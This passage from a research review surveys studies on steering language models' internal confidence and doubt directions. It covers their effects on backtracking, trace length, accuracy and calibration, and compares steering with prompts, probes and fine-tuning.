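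Confidence tends to rise as a trace goes on, so a confidence direction might really represent position in the trace. To test this, Cheng and colleagues built another direction from proposals at similar points in their traces. The matching removed 83% of the difference in position, and the new direction kept 89% of the effect on backtracking. But confident proposals presumably also come from easier problems, and matching positions doesn't remove that difference.

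Cheng and colleagues also leave open whether models naturally rely on this direction as heavily as steering does. In unsteered traces from Olmo and Qwen, activations that pointed further along it tended to belong to final proposals, with rank correlations of 0.49 and 0.64. In R1-Distill the correlation was zero, although the activations predicted backtracking words in all three models. A model can also stop without being confident, since some traces end with the model remarking on how long it has spent and settling for an answer.

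### Steering compared with writing a confident sentence

The previous section showed that inserted sentences can change what a model does next, so steering should be compared with editing the trace. Cheng and colleagues took mid-trace proposals after which the model had backtracked. They either replaced each proposal with a confident sentence, such as "Therefore, my final answer is X", or added the sentence after it. As a control, they used the neutral sentence "So the answer is X". The table shows how often the model ended its trace within the next 128 tokens.

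| | Olmo 3 Think | Qwen 3 | R1-Distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 3% | 7% | 11% |
| Replace with confident sentence | +3.0 points | +6.6 | +15.2 |
| Add neutral sentence | +6.2 | +18.2 | +23.8 |
| Add confident sentence | +15.9 | +27.3 | +44.2 |
| Steer last token of proposal, α = 1 | +10.5 | +15.6 | +26.2 |

Adding a confident sentence worked best, but much of its effect came from repeating the answer. A neutral sentence that repeated the answer also had a large effect, perhaps because models often state an answer twice in a row when they are about to stop. The confident wording added about 10, 9 and 20 points beyond the neutral sentence in the three models. Steering, which doesn't repeat the answer, added slightly more than the confident wording did in every model.

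Steering also lowered the chance that the next word was a backtracking word by 48 to 71 percentage points, while the share of traces that ended rose by far less. So in most cases, the model no longer wrote "Wait" at that point but still kept reasoning.

For the opposite test, Cheng and colleagues used final proposals, after which the models nearly always ended their traces within 256 tokens. In Qwen, replacing the proposal with a hedged one lowered the share of traces that ended within that limit by 15.8 points, while adding a hedge after the proposal lowered it by only 4.6 points. Steering with α = −1 lowered it by 27.8 points. An added hedge such as "Perhaps the answer is X" repeats the answer, which may offset the doubt. They conclude that steering is more reliable than changing the wording. Their results support this for the sentences they tried, but a sentence that points to a specific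 mistake, like the one Theron inserted, might work better.

Steering can also change the wording of a proposal. Cheng and colleagues deleted proposals and had the models regenerate them with α = ±0.5, for up to 128 tokens. Steering towards confidence usually reproduced the original sentence or made it firmer. In one AIME problem, Olmo had proposed 107 and then wondered whether the answer was smaller. When steered towards confidence, it wrote "So I'll go with 107" and finished.

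Steering towards doubt made the models hedge their proposed answers or propose none. Before steering, Qwen was about to choose option D on a chemistry question. After steering, it wrote "But let's think about another possibility" instead. R1-Distill originally expressed confidence that a lunch cost $155. After steering, it gave the same figure, checked the problem again and then wrote "Wait, hold on". The original answer was right in all three examples, so the added doubt was unnecessary and the added confidence did no harm. These examples are only illustrations, and there is no count of how often the wording changed.

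### Steering the rest of the trace

The effect of steering a single token may fade, so Cheng and colleagues also steered every token after a proposal. The table shows results for the best strength they found in each direction. The changes in length and later proposals cover only continuations from mid-trace proposals, while accuracy also includes continuations from final proposals.

| Model | α | Length in tokens | Later proposals | Accuracy |
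|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | −0.25 | +3,472 | +6.0 | +0.2 points |
| Olmo 3 Think | +0.75 | −1,906 | −6.2 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 3 | −0.25 | +2,183 | +4.9 | −0.7 |
| Qwen 3 | +0.25 | −618 | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| R1-Distill | −0.1 | +1,877 | +3.3 | −1.2 |
| R1-Distill | +0.5 | −1,446 | −4.4 | 0.0 |

Steering towards doubt made the models propose an answer three to six more times and write thousands of extra tokens, with no clear gain in accuracy. This is consistent with Scalena and colleagues' earlier finding that models often settle on an answer well before the trace ends.

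The models tolerated much less steering towards doubt than towards confidence. At α = −0.5, Qwen's continuations grew by about 19,600 tokens and its accuracy fell by 41 points. Olmo lost 5 points at the same strength, and R1-Distill lost 7 at only −0.25. Some of this loss comes from missing answers rather than wrong ones, because heavily steered traces often never finish.

Average accuracy could hide answers that change in both directions. To look for these, Cheng and colleagues selected wrong proposals on problems where the model had proposed the right answer at some point, and right proposals on problems where it had ended with a wrong answer in at least one trace. Adding up their counts for the three models gives:

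| What happened | Unsteered | Towards doubt | Towards confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposal, right final answer (of 744) | 121 (16%) | 136 (18%) | 97 (13%) |
| Right proposal, wrong final answer (of 652) | 58 (9%) | 73 (11%) | 45 (7%) |

Steering towards doubt led the model to correct 15 more wrong answers, but also to change 15 more right answers to wrong ones. Steering towards confidence led it to change 13 fewer right answers to wrong ones, but also to correct 24 fewer wrong answers. These counts come from fewer than 200 proposals of each kind, with four continuations each, so the differences could be due to chance. Still, there is no sign in them that the extra doubt mainly affected wrong answers.

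### The cost of steering from the start

In ordinary use, nobody knows in advance where a model will propose an answer. Cheng and colleagues therefore also steered towards confidence from the first token, with a small α of 0.1. Average length fell by 15.2% in Olmo, 8.4% in Qwen and 20.0% in R1-Distill. Average accuracy across the five datasets fell by 2.3, 0.4 and 1.2 points respectively, and only Olmo's loss was clearly larger than chance would explain.

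The most visible loss was on AIME 2026, where Olmo's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 75.8%. Each model tried the 30 problems four times, so Olmo went from 97 correct answers out of 120 to 91. The 95% interval runs from a loss of 13.3 points to a gain of 2.5, so this result alone doesn't show that steering did harm. Cheng and colleagues suggest that early confidence makes the model stick with a poor approach at steps where it should have reconsidered.

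If they are right, it should help to leave the first part of the trace alone. When they delayed steering until the model had written 5,000 tokens, Olmo's AIME accuracy was 79.2% and its average loss shrank to 0.7 points, but the reduction in length also fell by about half, to 7.1%. Qwen's accuracy ended slightly above its unsteered level, with a reduction in length of only 3.0%. R1-Distill's results don't fit as well. Its AIME accuracy was 63.3% without steering, 60.8% with steering from the start and 58.3% with the delay, although these differences could also be due to chance.

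On MMLU-Pro, responses from Qwen and R1-Distill averaged fewer than 4,000 tokens without steering, so delayed steering would never begin in many of them. Some of the recovered accuracy must therefore come from steering fewer responses rather than from better timing.

### Reading doubt from words

The directions that Braun and colleagues built from words can be used to read uncertainty from a trace, as the tool U-Lens does, or to change it through steering. The evidence for reading uncertainty is much stronger than the evidence for changing it.

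U-Lens measures how far an activation points along each of the four directions. To get a single score for a trace, it multiplies two numbers:

S = A × H

A comes from the four readings at the marker that ends the trace. It depends on whether the readings lean towards doubt or certainty, not on their overall strength. H is the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is higher when the probability is spread over many tokens.

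Braun and colleagues tested U-Lens on three reasoning models with four sets of questions. Wrong answers tend to come with longer traces, and length alone predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.686. The researchers therefore also calculated AUROC among responses of similar length. On this measure, U-Lens beat the best competing method on all three models, scoring 0.684 against 0.662 for Gemma 4 31B, 0.710 against 0.691 for Qwen3.5 27B, and 0.683 against 0.636 for Magistral Small.

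The claim that U-Lens also does best without this adjustment holds on average across models, but not for every model. In Magistral it scored 0.657, below the 0.678 for length alone. The adjusted comparison still suggests that the directions contain information about errors. With A alone, AUROC was between 0.663 and 0.676, so the word-based reading has some value even without the token probabilities. These results show discrimination, not calibration, since S isn't a probability.

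For steering, Braun and colleagues add one of the four directions in proportion to the length of the current activation:

h′ = h + λ‖h‖v

In examples from Qwen3.5, steering towards doubt makes the model hesitate over simple questions. Most of these examples steer only the prompt, with the model's reasoning mode switched off. In one example with a trace, the ambiguity direction is added over 50 tokens, and the model loses confidence within those tokens.

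These examples are mainly illustrative. They come from one model at a fixed random seed, with no success rate and no comparison with random directions of the same size. The steering strengths (λ) range from 0.03 to 0.17, but each push applies at 23 layers and the pushes accumulate, so even a λ of 0.04 could add up to a push almost as long as the activation itself. The examples also don't show whether hesitation becomes more common when the answer is wrong.

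### A doubt direction that failed

A direction built to add doubt doesn't always do so. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, tested this in Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, using a pair of models called a natural language autoencoder. One model turns an activation into a written description, and the other turns the description back into an activation. An experimenter can edit the description and see how the rebuilt activation changes. The reconstruction captures only about 30% of the variation between activations in reasoning traces.

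Vitenko took 35 points in a single trace where the next paragraph began with a word such as "Wait" or "But". Each description ended by predicting what the model would write next. Replacing this prediction with one in which the model simply continues its calculation gave a direction called N:

N = average of (activation rebuilt from the edited text − activation rebuilt from the original text)

Replacing it with a prediction that the model would write "Wait, let me double-check that" gave another direction, P. The method scales each difference to length 1 before averaging. If P means "add doubt" and N means "carry on", adding P and subtracting N should both increase doubt.

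Vitenko steered towards doubt and towards confidence on 400 questions, mostly from GSM8K, applying the steering at the paragraph breaks of the trace. Without steering, a trace had on average 27 to 29 paragraphs whose first sentence contained a marker of doubt.

| Strength | Adding P: doubtful paragraphs | Adding P: length | Subtracting N: doubtful paragraphs | Subtracting N: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
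| 0.25 | +0.2 | +3% | +24.5 | +35% |
| 0.5 | +1.3 | +10% | +50.9 | +73% |
| 1.0 | −1.1 | +15% | +194.6 | +230% |

P had no detectable effect on the number of doubtful paragraphs. Subtracting N at the lowest strength nearly doubled that number, from 28.7 to 53.2, with no clear change in accuracy. At the highest strength, 55% of responses reached the length limit and accuracy fell by 5 points.

Vitenko suggests that P failed because the model was already about to express doubt at all 35 points. If d is an activation just before doubt and c is one just before an ordinary step, the "carry on" edit changes d into c, so N is c − d. Subtracting N therefore adds d − c, a proper contrast between doubt and its absence. The "add doubt" edit changes d into something close to d, so P consists almost entirely of small accidental differences, and scaling P to length 1 enlarges them. This would also explain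 why P and N are nearly at right angles (cosine similarity 0.022) rather than opposite, as one might expect.

A smaller test supports this explanation. When Vitenko applied the "add doubt" edit to single activations before ordinary paragraphs, the share of next paragraphs that began with doubt rose from 8.8% to 35.1%. With a random vector of the same length, the share was 6.5%. The edit can therefore work where doubt is absent, so the choice of examples probably caused the failure.

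### Removing doubt without knowing which doubt is useful

Adding N steers away from doubt, and Vitenko tested this more thoroughly. On the full GSM8K test, it shortened Qwen3-1.7B's responses by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. A prompt asking the model to be concise shortened them by 34.9% with no clear loss of accuracy. On MATH-500, a harder set, adding N shortened responses by 31.3% and lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. Accuracy did not fall on the easiest of the five difficulty levels, but it fell by 8.2 points on the hardest.

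Larger models didn't reliably avoid this loss. Vitenko used a linear map to transfer N to three bigger Qwen3 models, the largest with 235 billion parameters. On 128 competition problems, the original model lost 7.0 points and the bigger ones lost between 3.2 and 5.6.

The amount of visible doubt is a poor guide to how much checking the model does. In a small test, N and an ordinary difference-in-means direction each removed about 90% of doubtful paragraphs, but N shortened the typical trace by 55% and the other direction by only 27%. The count of doubtful paragraphs also relies on English markers alone, and Qwen3-1.7B switched into Chinese in 37% of its responses to the competition problems when steered with N. The count may therefore have missed some checks that continued in Chinese.

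Ideally, steering would remove only needless checks. Vitenko classified episodes of doubt in 1,000 unsteered maths traces by asking for an answer before and after each one. Only 1.8% of episodes turned a wrong answer into a right one, while 41% kept a right answer. In most of the rest, the answer stayed wrong. But directions built separately from useful and needless doubt had a cosine similarity of 0.98 to 0.99, so removing one kind with a fixed direction would remove the other too.

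A probe that read the activations at each paragraph break could predict whether a useful check was about to start, with an AUROC of 0.84. Vitenko switched steering off when the probe predicted a useful check, and compared this with switching it off equally often at random. Using the probe saved fewer tokens, 20.1% against 29.5%, and accuracy was no better. Useful checks are so rare that even a probe with a good AUROC can raise many false alarms, each of which leaves a needless check in place.

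## Can steering make stated confidence match accuracy?

Steering can bring stated confidence much closer to accuracy, at least in small models that aren't writing long reasoning traces. Applying the same steering to every question seems to help mostly by lowering the average stated confidence, which ordinary rescaling does at least as well. Steering that varies with the question can probably do more, but it needs a separate estimate of whether the model will be right, and showing the user that estimate would be simpler.

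### One push for every question, or a different one for each

In the earlier example with 100 questions, applying the same push to every question could turn Model A into Model B by lowering each stated confidence of 90% to 60%.

Turning A into C requires adaptive steering, whose strength depends on the question. Stated confidence stays at 90% for the 50 stronger answers and falls by 60 points for the 50 weaker ones. This requires a way to tell the two groups apart before steering starts.

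Applying the same shift to the activations can still change some stated confidence levels more than others, so we need to check the results to see whether steering also improves discrimination.

### Finding what inflates confidence

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that push stated confidence too high. They mainly tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, neither of which is a reasoning model. Each model answered a factual question and then, in a second turn, rated its confidence from 0 to 99.

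To trace confidence back through the model, they needed a quantity that they could calculate before the model wrote a number. They used the gap between two averages:

gap = (average score for high numbers) − (average score for low numbers)

The scores are those the model gives to possible next tokens. The high numbers run from 70 to 99 and the low ones from 0 to 30. A large gap between their scores means the model is about to state high confidence.

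They then took questions that a model had got wrong and replaced its answer with the right one, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. The model's confidence rose in some cases and fell sharply in others. The researchers used only the cases where it fell sharply to look for the source of the inflated confidence.

A transformer layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each position separately. For every connection between two such components, the method estimates

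contribution = (change in the sender's output) × (effect on the gap of a change in the receiver's input)

If swapping the answers changes the sender's output by 2 units, and each unit at the receiver raises the gap by 0.5, the connection contributes 1 to the gap. This effect per unit can differ between the two versions of the text, so the method averages it over five points between them. A component's total is the sum of its connections' contributions.

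The ten components with the highest totals were much the same on three sets of questions (PopQA, MMLU and NQOpen). Any two sets shared at least eight of the ten in both models. All three sets had eight in common in Qwen and seven in Llama. In Qwen they were almost all MLP blocks in the last third of the network. Removing the 3,000 most important connections, out of more than 500,000, eliminated 74% to 79% of the gap. (Not every high-ranking component mattered on its own. Swapping the output of several early MLP blocks in Llama had no effect.)

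These components seem to respond to whether an answer is the model's own, and hardly at all to whether it is correct. In one example, Qwen had wrongly called someone an architect. The researchers replaced "architect" with the correct answer, "politician", with plausible wrong answers such as "priest", and with unrelated phrases such as "board game". Across many questions, correct answers lowered the gap by 8.50 on average, plausible wrong answers by 7.71, and unrelated phrases by 8.68. So the model was more confident in its own answer than in any replacement. A direction built from this contrast contains little information about correctness, so it is unlikely to help tell correct answers from wrong ones.

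### What a uniform push achieves

To steer the model, Zhao and colleagues averaged the difference in each component's output between the original and the corrected text. They then subtracted α times that average from each of the ten components' outputs at the last token before the confidence rating. They made the same adjustment for every question. Accuracy couldn't change because the answer was already written.

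| Model and questions | ECE: unsteered → lowest | Brier: unsteered → lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct: PopQA | 0.492 → 0.111 | 0.430 → 0.130 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct: MMLU | 0.281 → 0.188 | 0.310 → 0.263 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct: NQOpen | 0.551 → 0.103 | 0.485 → 0.159 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct: PopQA | 0.570 → 0.020 | 0.495 → 0.146 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct: MMLU | 0.171 → 0.074 | 0.265 → 0.242 |
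| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct: NQOpen | 0.507 → 0.088 | 0.453 → 0.199 |

These improvements are large, and the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved similarly, with ECE falling from 0.647 to 0.068 on PopQA. But no AUROC is reported, so we have to infer from the Brier scores whether confidence became more informative.

For Qwen2.5-3B, subtracting ECE from average stated confidence gives rough accuracies of 17% on PopQA, 62% on MMLU and 21% on NQOpen. A model that always stated these percentages as its confidence, like Model B, would have Brier scores of about 0.14, 0.23 and 0.16. The steered model's best scores were 0.130, 0.263 and 0.159, which are slightly better on PopQA and NQOpen but worse on MMLU. The effect of steering therefore looks much more like the step from Model A to Model B than the step from A to C.

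The best steering strength was usually between 0.5 and 0.6, though Llama's ECE on MMLU was still falling at 0.8. Zhao and colleagues suggest that stronger steering removes useful information about confidence along with the bias. A simpler explanation fits Qwen, whose ECE and Brier score on PopQA were both 0.170 at α = 0.8, about the same as its accuracy. A model that is right 17% of the time gets exactly those scores by stating 0% confidence in every answer, so steering had apparently lowered nearly all of Qwen's stated confidences to about 0%. Moderate steering would then have worked best because it left them near the average accuracy.

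Llama's results on PopQA also show some loss of information. When α rose from 0.5 to 0.6, ECE fell from 0.063 to 0.020, but the Brier score rose from 0.146 to 0.161. The answers were the same, so this is most likely because the stated confidence had become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Choosing between these two strengths by ECE alone would have meant picking 0.6, the less informative setting.

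The researchers also tried rescaling stated confidence outside the model with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to convert it into a probability. For four of the six rows above, they fitted the curve on half the questions and tested it on the other half. Platt scaling gave a lower ECE than steering in all four, for example 0.008 against 0.020 for Llama on PopQA and 0.016 against 0.103 for Qwen on NQOpen, even though each steering figure was the best from the whole range of strengths. The researchers don't claim that steering beats such methods, and present its improvement mainly as evidence that these components inflate confidence.

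### Certainty as the default

If a few components raise confidence regardless of the question, high confidence may be a model's default. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) argue for something like this in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, which studies Qwen3-4B. They switched off the model's mode for writing long reasoning traces.

The questions were small logic puzzles. For example, a pencil is in the red, white or blue box, and it isn't in the white one. Asked whether it is in the blue box, the model should say that it might be. If the story also rules out the red box, the model should say that it is. Qwen3-4B answered with certainty whenever certainty was justified. When the story left the question open, it was still certain 14% of the time when it expressed itself in words, 27% when the prompt let it say "I don't know", and 80% when it rated its confidence from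 1 to 5.

To find what produced the hedging, the researchers used transcoders, which approximate an MLP block with many features, only a few of them active at once. They looked for features that were more active in the open stories and pushed the next word towards "might" or "could" and away from "is". When they switched off the top 20 in stories where the model had correctly hedged, hedging fell from 99% to zero. Switching off the 20 strongest certainty features had no effect on the definite answers. They conclude that certainty is the default, supported by many shared features, and that a small set of uncertainty features overrides it, so overconfidence would result when this override is too weak.

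Strengthening the override by tripling the activity of the 20 features corrected 32 of 34 errors in wording and 30 of 82 cases where the model should have said "I don't know", but only 1 of 241 errors in the numerical rating. In the rating errors, the model gave the rating 5 an average probability of 0.95, which was too high for the stronger override to overcome.

Some of the numerical errors may be reasonable responses. The model had to rate its confidence in the answer to a yes/no question without answering first, so a 5 could reasonably express confidence that the question couldn't be settled. Even so, the contrast suggests that a direction built from hedging words may not correct stated confidence.

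The researchers also boosted these features only in stories that the model had got wrong. In ordinary use, nobody knows which answers are wrong, and we don't know how often the same boost would have made the model hedge correct answers.

Some evidence suggests that a uniform boost would affect some answers more than others. In a second test, the model judged whether someone could do various things, such as chop a carrot with a sword. For likely events, the boost made some fairly certain answers fairly uncertain but left the very certain ones unchanged, and increasing it had no further effect. For unlikely events, the shift towards doubt grew with every increase. However, this test measured how likely the events were, not whether the model's answers were right.

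### Steering towards ambiguity

Steering with a direction that represents a specific reason for doubt might work better than steering with one that represents doubt in general. In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) tried a direction that represents ambiguity on seven models, from Phi-4-mini-instruct to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Some, such as Qwen3.5-27B, can write reasoning traces, but to measure confidence they prompted every model to give only its answer.

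The directions come from pairs of sentences that differ as little as possible. "John and Anna are married" could mean that they are married to each other or to other people, and adding "to each other" removes the ambiguity. For each of four kinds of ambiguity, the direction is the difference in means between the ambiguous sentences and the clear ones. Adding this direction made the models somewhat more likely to call a sentence ambiguous, and the effect was stronger for sentences that were in fact ambiguous.

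Steering did little for calibration. Most of the results concern token probabilities, because stated confidence was much less well calibrated even before steering. In Llama-3.3-70B, the ambiguity directions beat most of 20 random directions in some settings, but not consistently across the sets of questions and the two ways of measuring confidence. In six of the seven models, any gain in the usefulness of token-based confidence disappeared once the researchers rescaled the figures with an ordinary calibration method, so steering had apparently done nothing there that rescaling couldn't do.

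Steering can also make a model doubt a correct answer for a false reason. In one example, an unsteered model was asked when the current Dalai Lama was born and said 1935 with full confidence. When steered towards ambiguity, the model gave the same answer with slightly less confidence, and justified its doubt by inventing a successor born in 1965.

The directions were more useful in training. The method, called DART (direction-aligned regularization for tuning), fine-tunes the model on ordinary questions and answers with the loss

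L = (1 − p) × (usual training loss) + p × ‖change in activation outside the ambiguity directions‖²

where p is the probability that the model gives to the right answer. If p is 0.1, the usual loss gets 90% of the weight, and the model mostly learns to answer better. If p is 0.9, the second term dominates. It discourages the model from changing its activations at the chosen layer, except along the ambiguity directions.

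The table gives results for Llama-3.3-70B on AmbigQA, a set of open-domain questions, many of them ambiguous. Confidence is derived from token probabilities. The calibration error is a smoothed version of ECE that needs no bins. Usefulness measures how well the confidence scores help someone decide when to rely on an answer.

| Method | Calibration error | Usefulness | Answer quality (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
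| None | 0.543 | 0.540 | 0.554 |
| Steering | 0.458 | 0.599 | 0.504 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.127 | 0.777 | 0.628 |
| DART with random directions | 0.136 | 0.774 | 0.614 |
| DART with ambiguity directions | 0.090 | 0.778 | 0.596 |

Steering with a very large vector, twice as long as the average activation, made the answers worse. Any kind of fine-tuning produces most of the improvement in the last three rows. The ambiguity directions seem to help with calibration, since they reduced calibration error more than random directions did. But they added almost nothing to usefulness, and the answers were slightly worse than after ordinary fine-tuning. DART's gains were generally smaller for stated confidence.

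### Asking for caution in the prompt

Anyone can also push a model towards doubt by telling it to be careful. SteerConf, a method by Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025), does so systematically, and despite the name it only changes the prompt. It asks each question five times, with instructions that range from "very cautious" to "very confident", and combines the results:

c = (average stated confidence) × (share of answers that agree) × 1 / (1 + σ/μ)

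Here μ is the average stated confidence and σ is the standard deviation of the five figures. Suppose a model states 40%, 60%, 80%, 90% and 90%, and gives the same answer four times out of five. The average is 72%, the agreement is 0.8, and the last factor is 0.79, so the combined confidence is about 45%. Both factors that multiply the average are at most 1, so the method can't raise the average, which helps an overconfident model but harms one that isn't.

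The tests used GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and GPT-4, none of which is a reasoning model. In the best cases, ECE fell by 39.8% and AUROC rose by 43.3%. The "very cautious" instruction also did quite well by itself. On an object-counting task, GPT-3.5 had stated 100% confidence in answers that were right only half the time. With the cautious prompt, answers with 100% stated confidence were right about 90% of the time, those with 10% were right about 10% of the time, and AUROC rose by 29%.

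The same instruction therefore lowered confidence more on wrong answers than on right ones, which is the step towards Model C. A model can apply an instruction differently depending on the question. Uniform steering should therefore be compared with instructions, which are easy to use and sometimes improve discrimination, while steering has so far shown little sign of doing so.

### Choosing the push for each question

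Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, adjust the steering for each question. They used base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, none of which is a reasoning model.

The method first trains a probe to predict the model's accuracy on each question. The model attempts each training question 50 times, and the share of right answers is the probe's target. The probe is a linear function of the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model starts to answer. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, it explained up to 55% of the variation in success rates on new questions. A further step adjusts the probe's output on held-out questions so that a prediction of 70% corresponds to a success rate of about 70%.

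Next, they find a direction for stated confidence. They ask the model to rate how sure it is that it could solve a problem, without solving it, and add one of eleven notes, such as an instruction to assume it is probably wrong. For each question, they subtract the average activation when the model stated less than 25% from the average when it stated more than 75%. Comparing within a question keeps question difficulty from influencing the direction. They argue that this also rules out any influence from the wording of the notes. But the notes produced the high and low ratings, so the direction may partly represent an instruction to be cautious.

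They then measure how average stated confidence changes with steering strength. For Llama on maths problems, it was 29% at α = −0.5, 45% without steering, 55% at α = 0.25 and 71% at α = 0.5. This curve can be used to find the strength needed for a target confidence. If the probe predicts 70% for a question, the strength should be just under 0.5, and if it predicts 30%, the strength should be just above −0.5.

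Finally, the steered model states its confidence 50 times, and these values are averaged. The model solves the problem in a separate run without steering, so steering doesn't change its answers. The table shows ECE on MATH, the only dataset on which the full method was tested.

| Model | Unsteered | SteerConf | Adaptive steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.463 | 0.037 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.243 | 0.033 |
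| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.195 | 0.107 |

Miao and Ungar describe this as a 4- to 7-fold improvement, but their figures work out to 4.0 for Llama, 10.6 for Mistral and 3.4 for Qwen. The average gap between stated confidence and success rate on each question also fell, from 20–40 points to 9–12. SteerConf may look weak here because these appear to be base models, which follow instructions less reliably than the chat models it was designed for.

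Adaptive steering probably makes stated confidence more informative, which uniform steering mostly failed to do. In Qwen, the probe explained about half of the variation between questions, while stating the overall success rate every time would explain none. However, the results again include no AUROC and no comparison with that baseline.

The confidence figure applies to the question rather than to a particular answer. If a model solves a problem in half of its attempts, the ideal figure is 50% whether the attempt the user sees is right or wrong. A user who asks for confidence once would also get a noisier figure than the average of 50 figures in the table.

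The curve may not carry over between settings either. With a direction built from maths problems, Qwen's average confidence on MMLU moved only between 58% and 69% across the range of strengths shown, so a target of 30% would need much stronger steering. Llama's unsteered average on MMLU was 48.5% in one experiment and 18.7% in another, so some difference in the set-up must have shifted confidence by about 30 points.

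### Two directions that hardly overlap

The model contains a good estimate of its accuracy but states poor confidence figures, and the researchers conclude that it fails to use the estimate when it reports. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the direction from which the probe reads accuracy is almost at right angles to the one that predicts stated confidence, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer. When the researchers removed ten directions for accuracy from the activations, a probe could still predict stated confidence almost as well as before.

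This fits the finding that swapping a right answer for a wrong one hardly affects the components that inflate confidence. It also explains why steering along the confidence direction can't by itself make stated confidence match accuracy. Steering changes the confidence the model reports, but the information about accuracy lies elsewhere, so something outside the model has to connect the two.

Miao and Ungar also compare a prompt that asks only for confidence with one that asks for confidence and a solution in the same response. This time they built the confidence and accuracy directions as differences in means. The cosine similarity between the two directions reached +0.26 with the first prompt and −0.63 with the second. They call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and argue that working on a problem disrupts the model's report of its confidence.

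The second prompt, however, asks for the confidence before the solution, and the activations come from the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. The change therefore can't result from written reasoning, though it might result from the expectation of having to solve the problem. So this result doesn't conflict with the earlier finding by Yoon and colleagues that writing a trace before stating confidence improves calibration. Steering confidence under the joint prompt also lowered accuracy, which is a good reason to ask for confidence in a separate run.

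### Why not print the probe's estimate?

The probe's estimate is the only part of this method designed to adjust stated confidence to each question. Steering is then used to make the model state that estimate, which the software already has. If steering works perfectly, the model repeats the estimate; otherwise, its stated confidence differs from the estimate by some error. Printing the estimate directly would take one reading of the activations instead of 50 steered responses. The published comparison omits the probe's own estimates, although they are the obvious baseline for the steered figures.

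Steering might improve on the probe's estimate by preserving some information from the model's own confidence reports. The curve describes an average question, so the same push leaves some questions above their target and others below it. If the model would have been unusually confident about a question without steering, some of that extra confidence should remain. This would help if it reflected information that the probe missed, but the unsteered figures were so poor that the difference could just as easily be noise.

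A second possible advantage of steering is that the model's later text can depend on the confidence it has stated. For example, a model that has written "30%" may go on to check its work. But software can also insert the probe's figure into the text, as Theron did with confidence tags. Steering would be worth the trouble if it changed the model's own judgement as well as the number it reports.

CORAL (Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens) uses a probe to correct a model's answer probabilities, without making the model state anything. Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026) designed it for multiple-choice questions and tested it on Mistral-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-7B-Chat, none of which are reasoning models. For each option, a probe uses the model's activations to predict the error in p, the probability the model gives that option. The error is 1 − p for the right option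 and −p for a wrong one. The method adjusts the predicted errors to sum to zero, then adds them to the original probabilities.

Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and the probe predicts errors of −0.2, +0.3, −0.05 and −0.05. Adding these to the original probabilities gives corrected probabilities of 0.3, 0.6, 0.05 and 0.05. This changes the model's choice from the first option to the second, whereas rescaling its confidence in the first option could not.

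On MMLU, CORAL raised Mistral's accuracy from 61.3% to 64.2% and lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.185 to 0.033. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, a probe trained on other questions raised Mistral's accuracy from 61.9% to 73.5% and lowered its ECE from 0.086 to 0.037. CORAL corrects the output probabilities without changing the activations, although the paper calls this steering. The method is close to reporting the probe's estimate directly, and it seems to work well. However, it doesn't affect stated confidence, and it needs a fixed list of options and thousands of labelled questions.

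Miao and colleagues also looked for individual features that matter for calibration, and found that removing any one of 300 candidates changed ECE by only about 0.0001 on average. A few components can still control stated confidence, but the information about whether the model is right is spread across the whole activation. This is another reason to expect that a correction needs a trained probe rather than adjustments to a handful of features.

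### What changes with a long trace

None of these experiments measured calibration after a long reasoning trace, because the models either weren't reasoning models or had to answer without reasoning. The steering part of the adaptive method might well transfer to reasoning models, since Cheng and colleagues shifted stated confidence in them with uniform steering.

The probe is more likely to need changes. It reads the activations before the model starts to answer, but a reasoning model's success depends mostly on what happens after that. The model may find a mistake after 5,000 tokens, or give up on an approach that looked promising. Reading the activations at the end of the trace should help, because a probe could then estimate whether this particular answer is right instead of how often the model solves such questions. Liu and colleagues found that, in reasoning models, a probe for unanswerable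 questions became more accurate as the trace went on.

A fair test would compare the steered model's stated confidence with the probe's estimates after the same traces, and with the stated confidence of a model trained for calibration with a method such as RLCR. It would also need to include kinds of question that neither the probe nor the calibrated model was trained on.

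## Does steering change the model's judgement or only its report?

Steering along a confidence direction can change a model's behaviour as well as the confidence it states. In Gemma 4 31B it also changed whether the model stood by its answer, and in reasoning models it changes how often they re-examine an answer. Steering seems to change how readily a model commits to an answer, but none of these experiments shows that it makes a model better at judging which of its answers are right.

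### How to tell them apart

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 60 right, and submits every answer with about 90% confidence. Steering then lowers its stated confidence to about 60%. If the model still submits all 100 answers, steering has changed only the report.

If a model had 60 of 100 answers right before steering, and now declines 18 of those questions and 12 of the other 40, it is acting on the doubt but is no more likely to decline when its answer was wrong. Its accuracy on the questions it still answers remains 60%. If it instead declines 6 questions that it had right and 24 that it had wrong, that accuracy rises to 77%. Only this last result would show better judgement.

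To tell whether steering changes the model's judgement or only its report, a test has to measure the model's stated confidence and a choice that ought to depend on that confidence, such as whether to decline, recheck, call a tool or resist a misleading hint. It also has to measure how well the confidence and the choice each separate right answers from wrong ones. Changed answers are harder to interpret, because steering can also change an answer by disrupting the model's reasoning.

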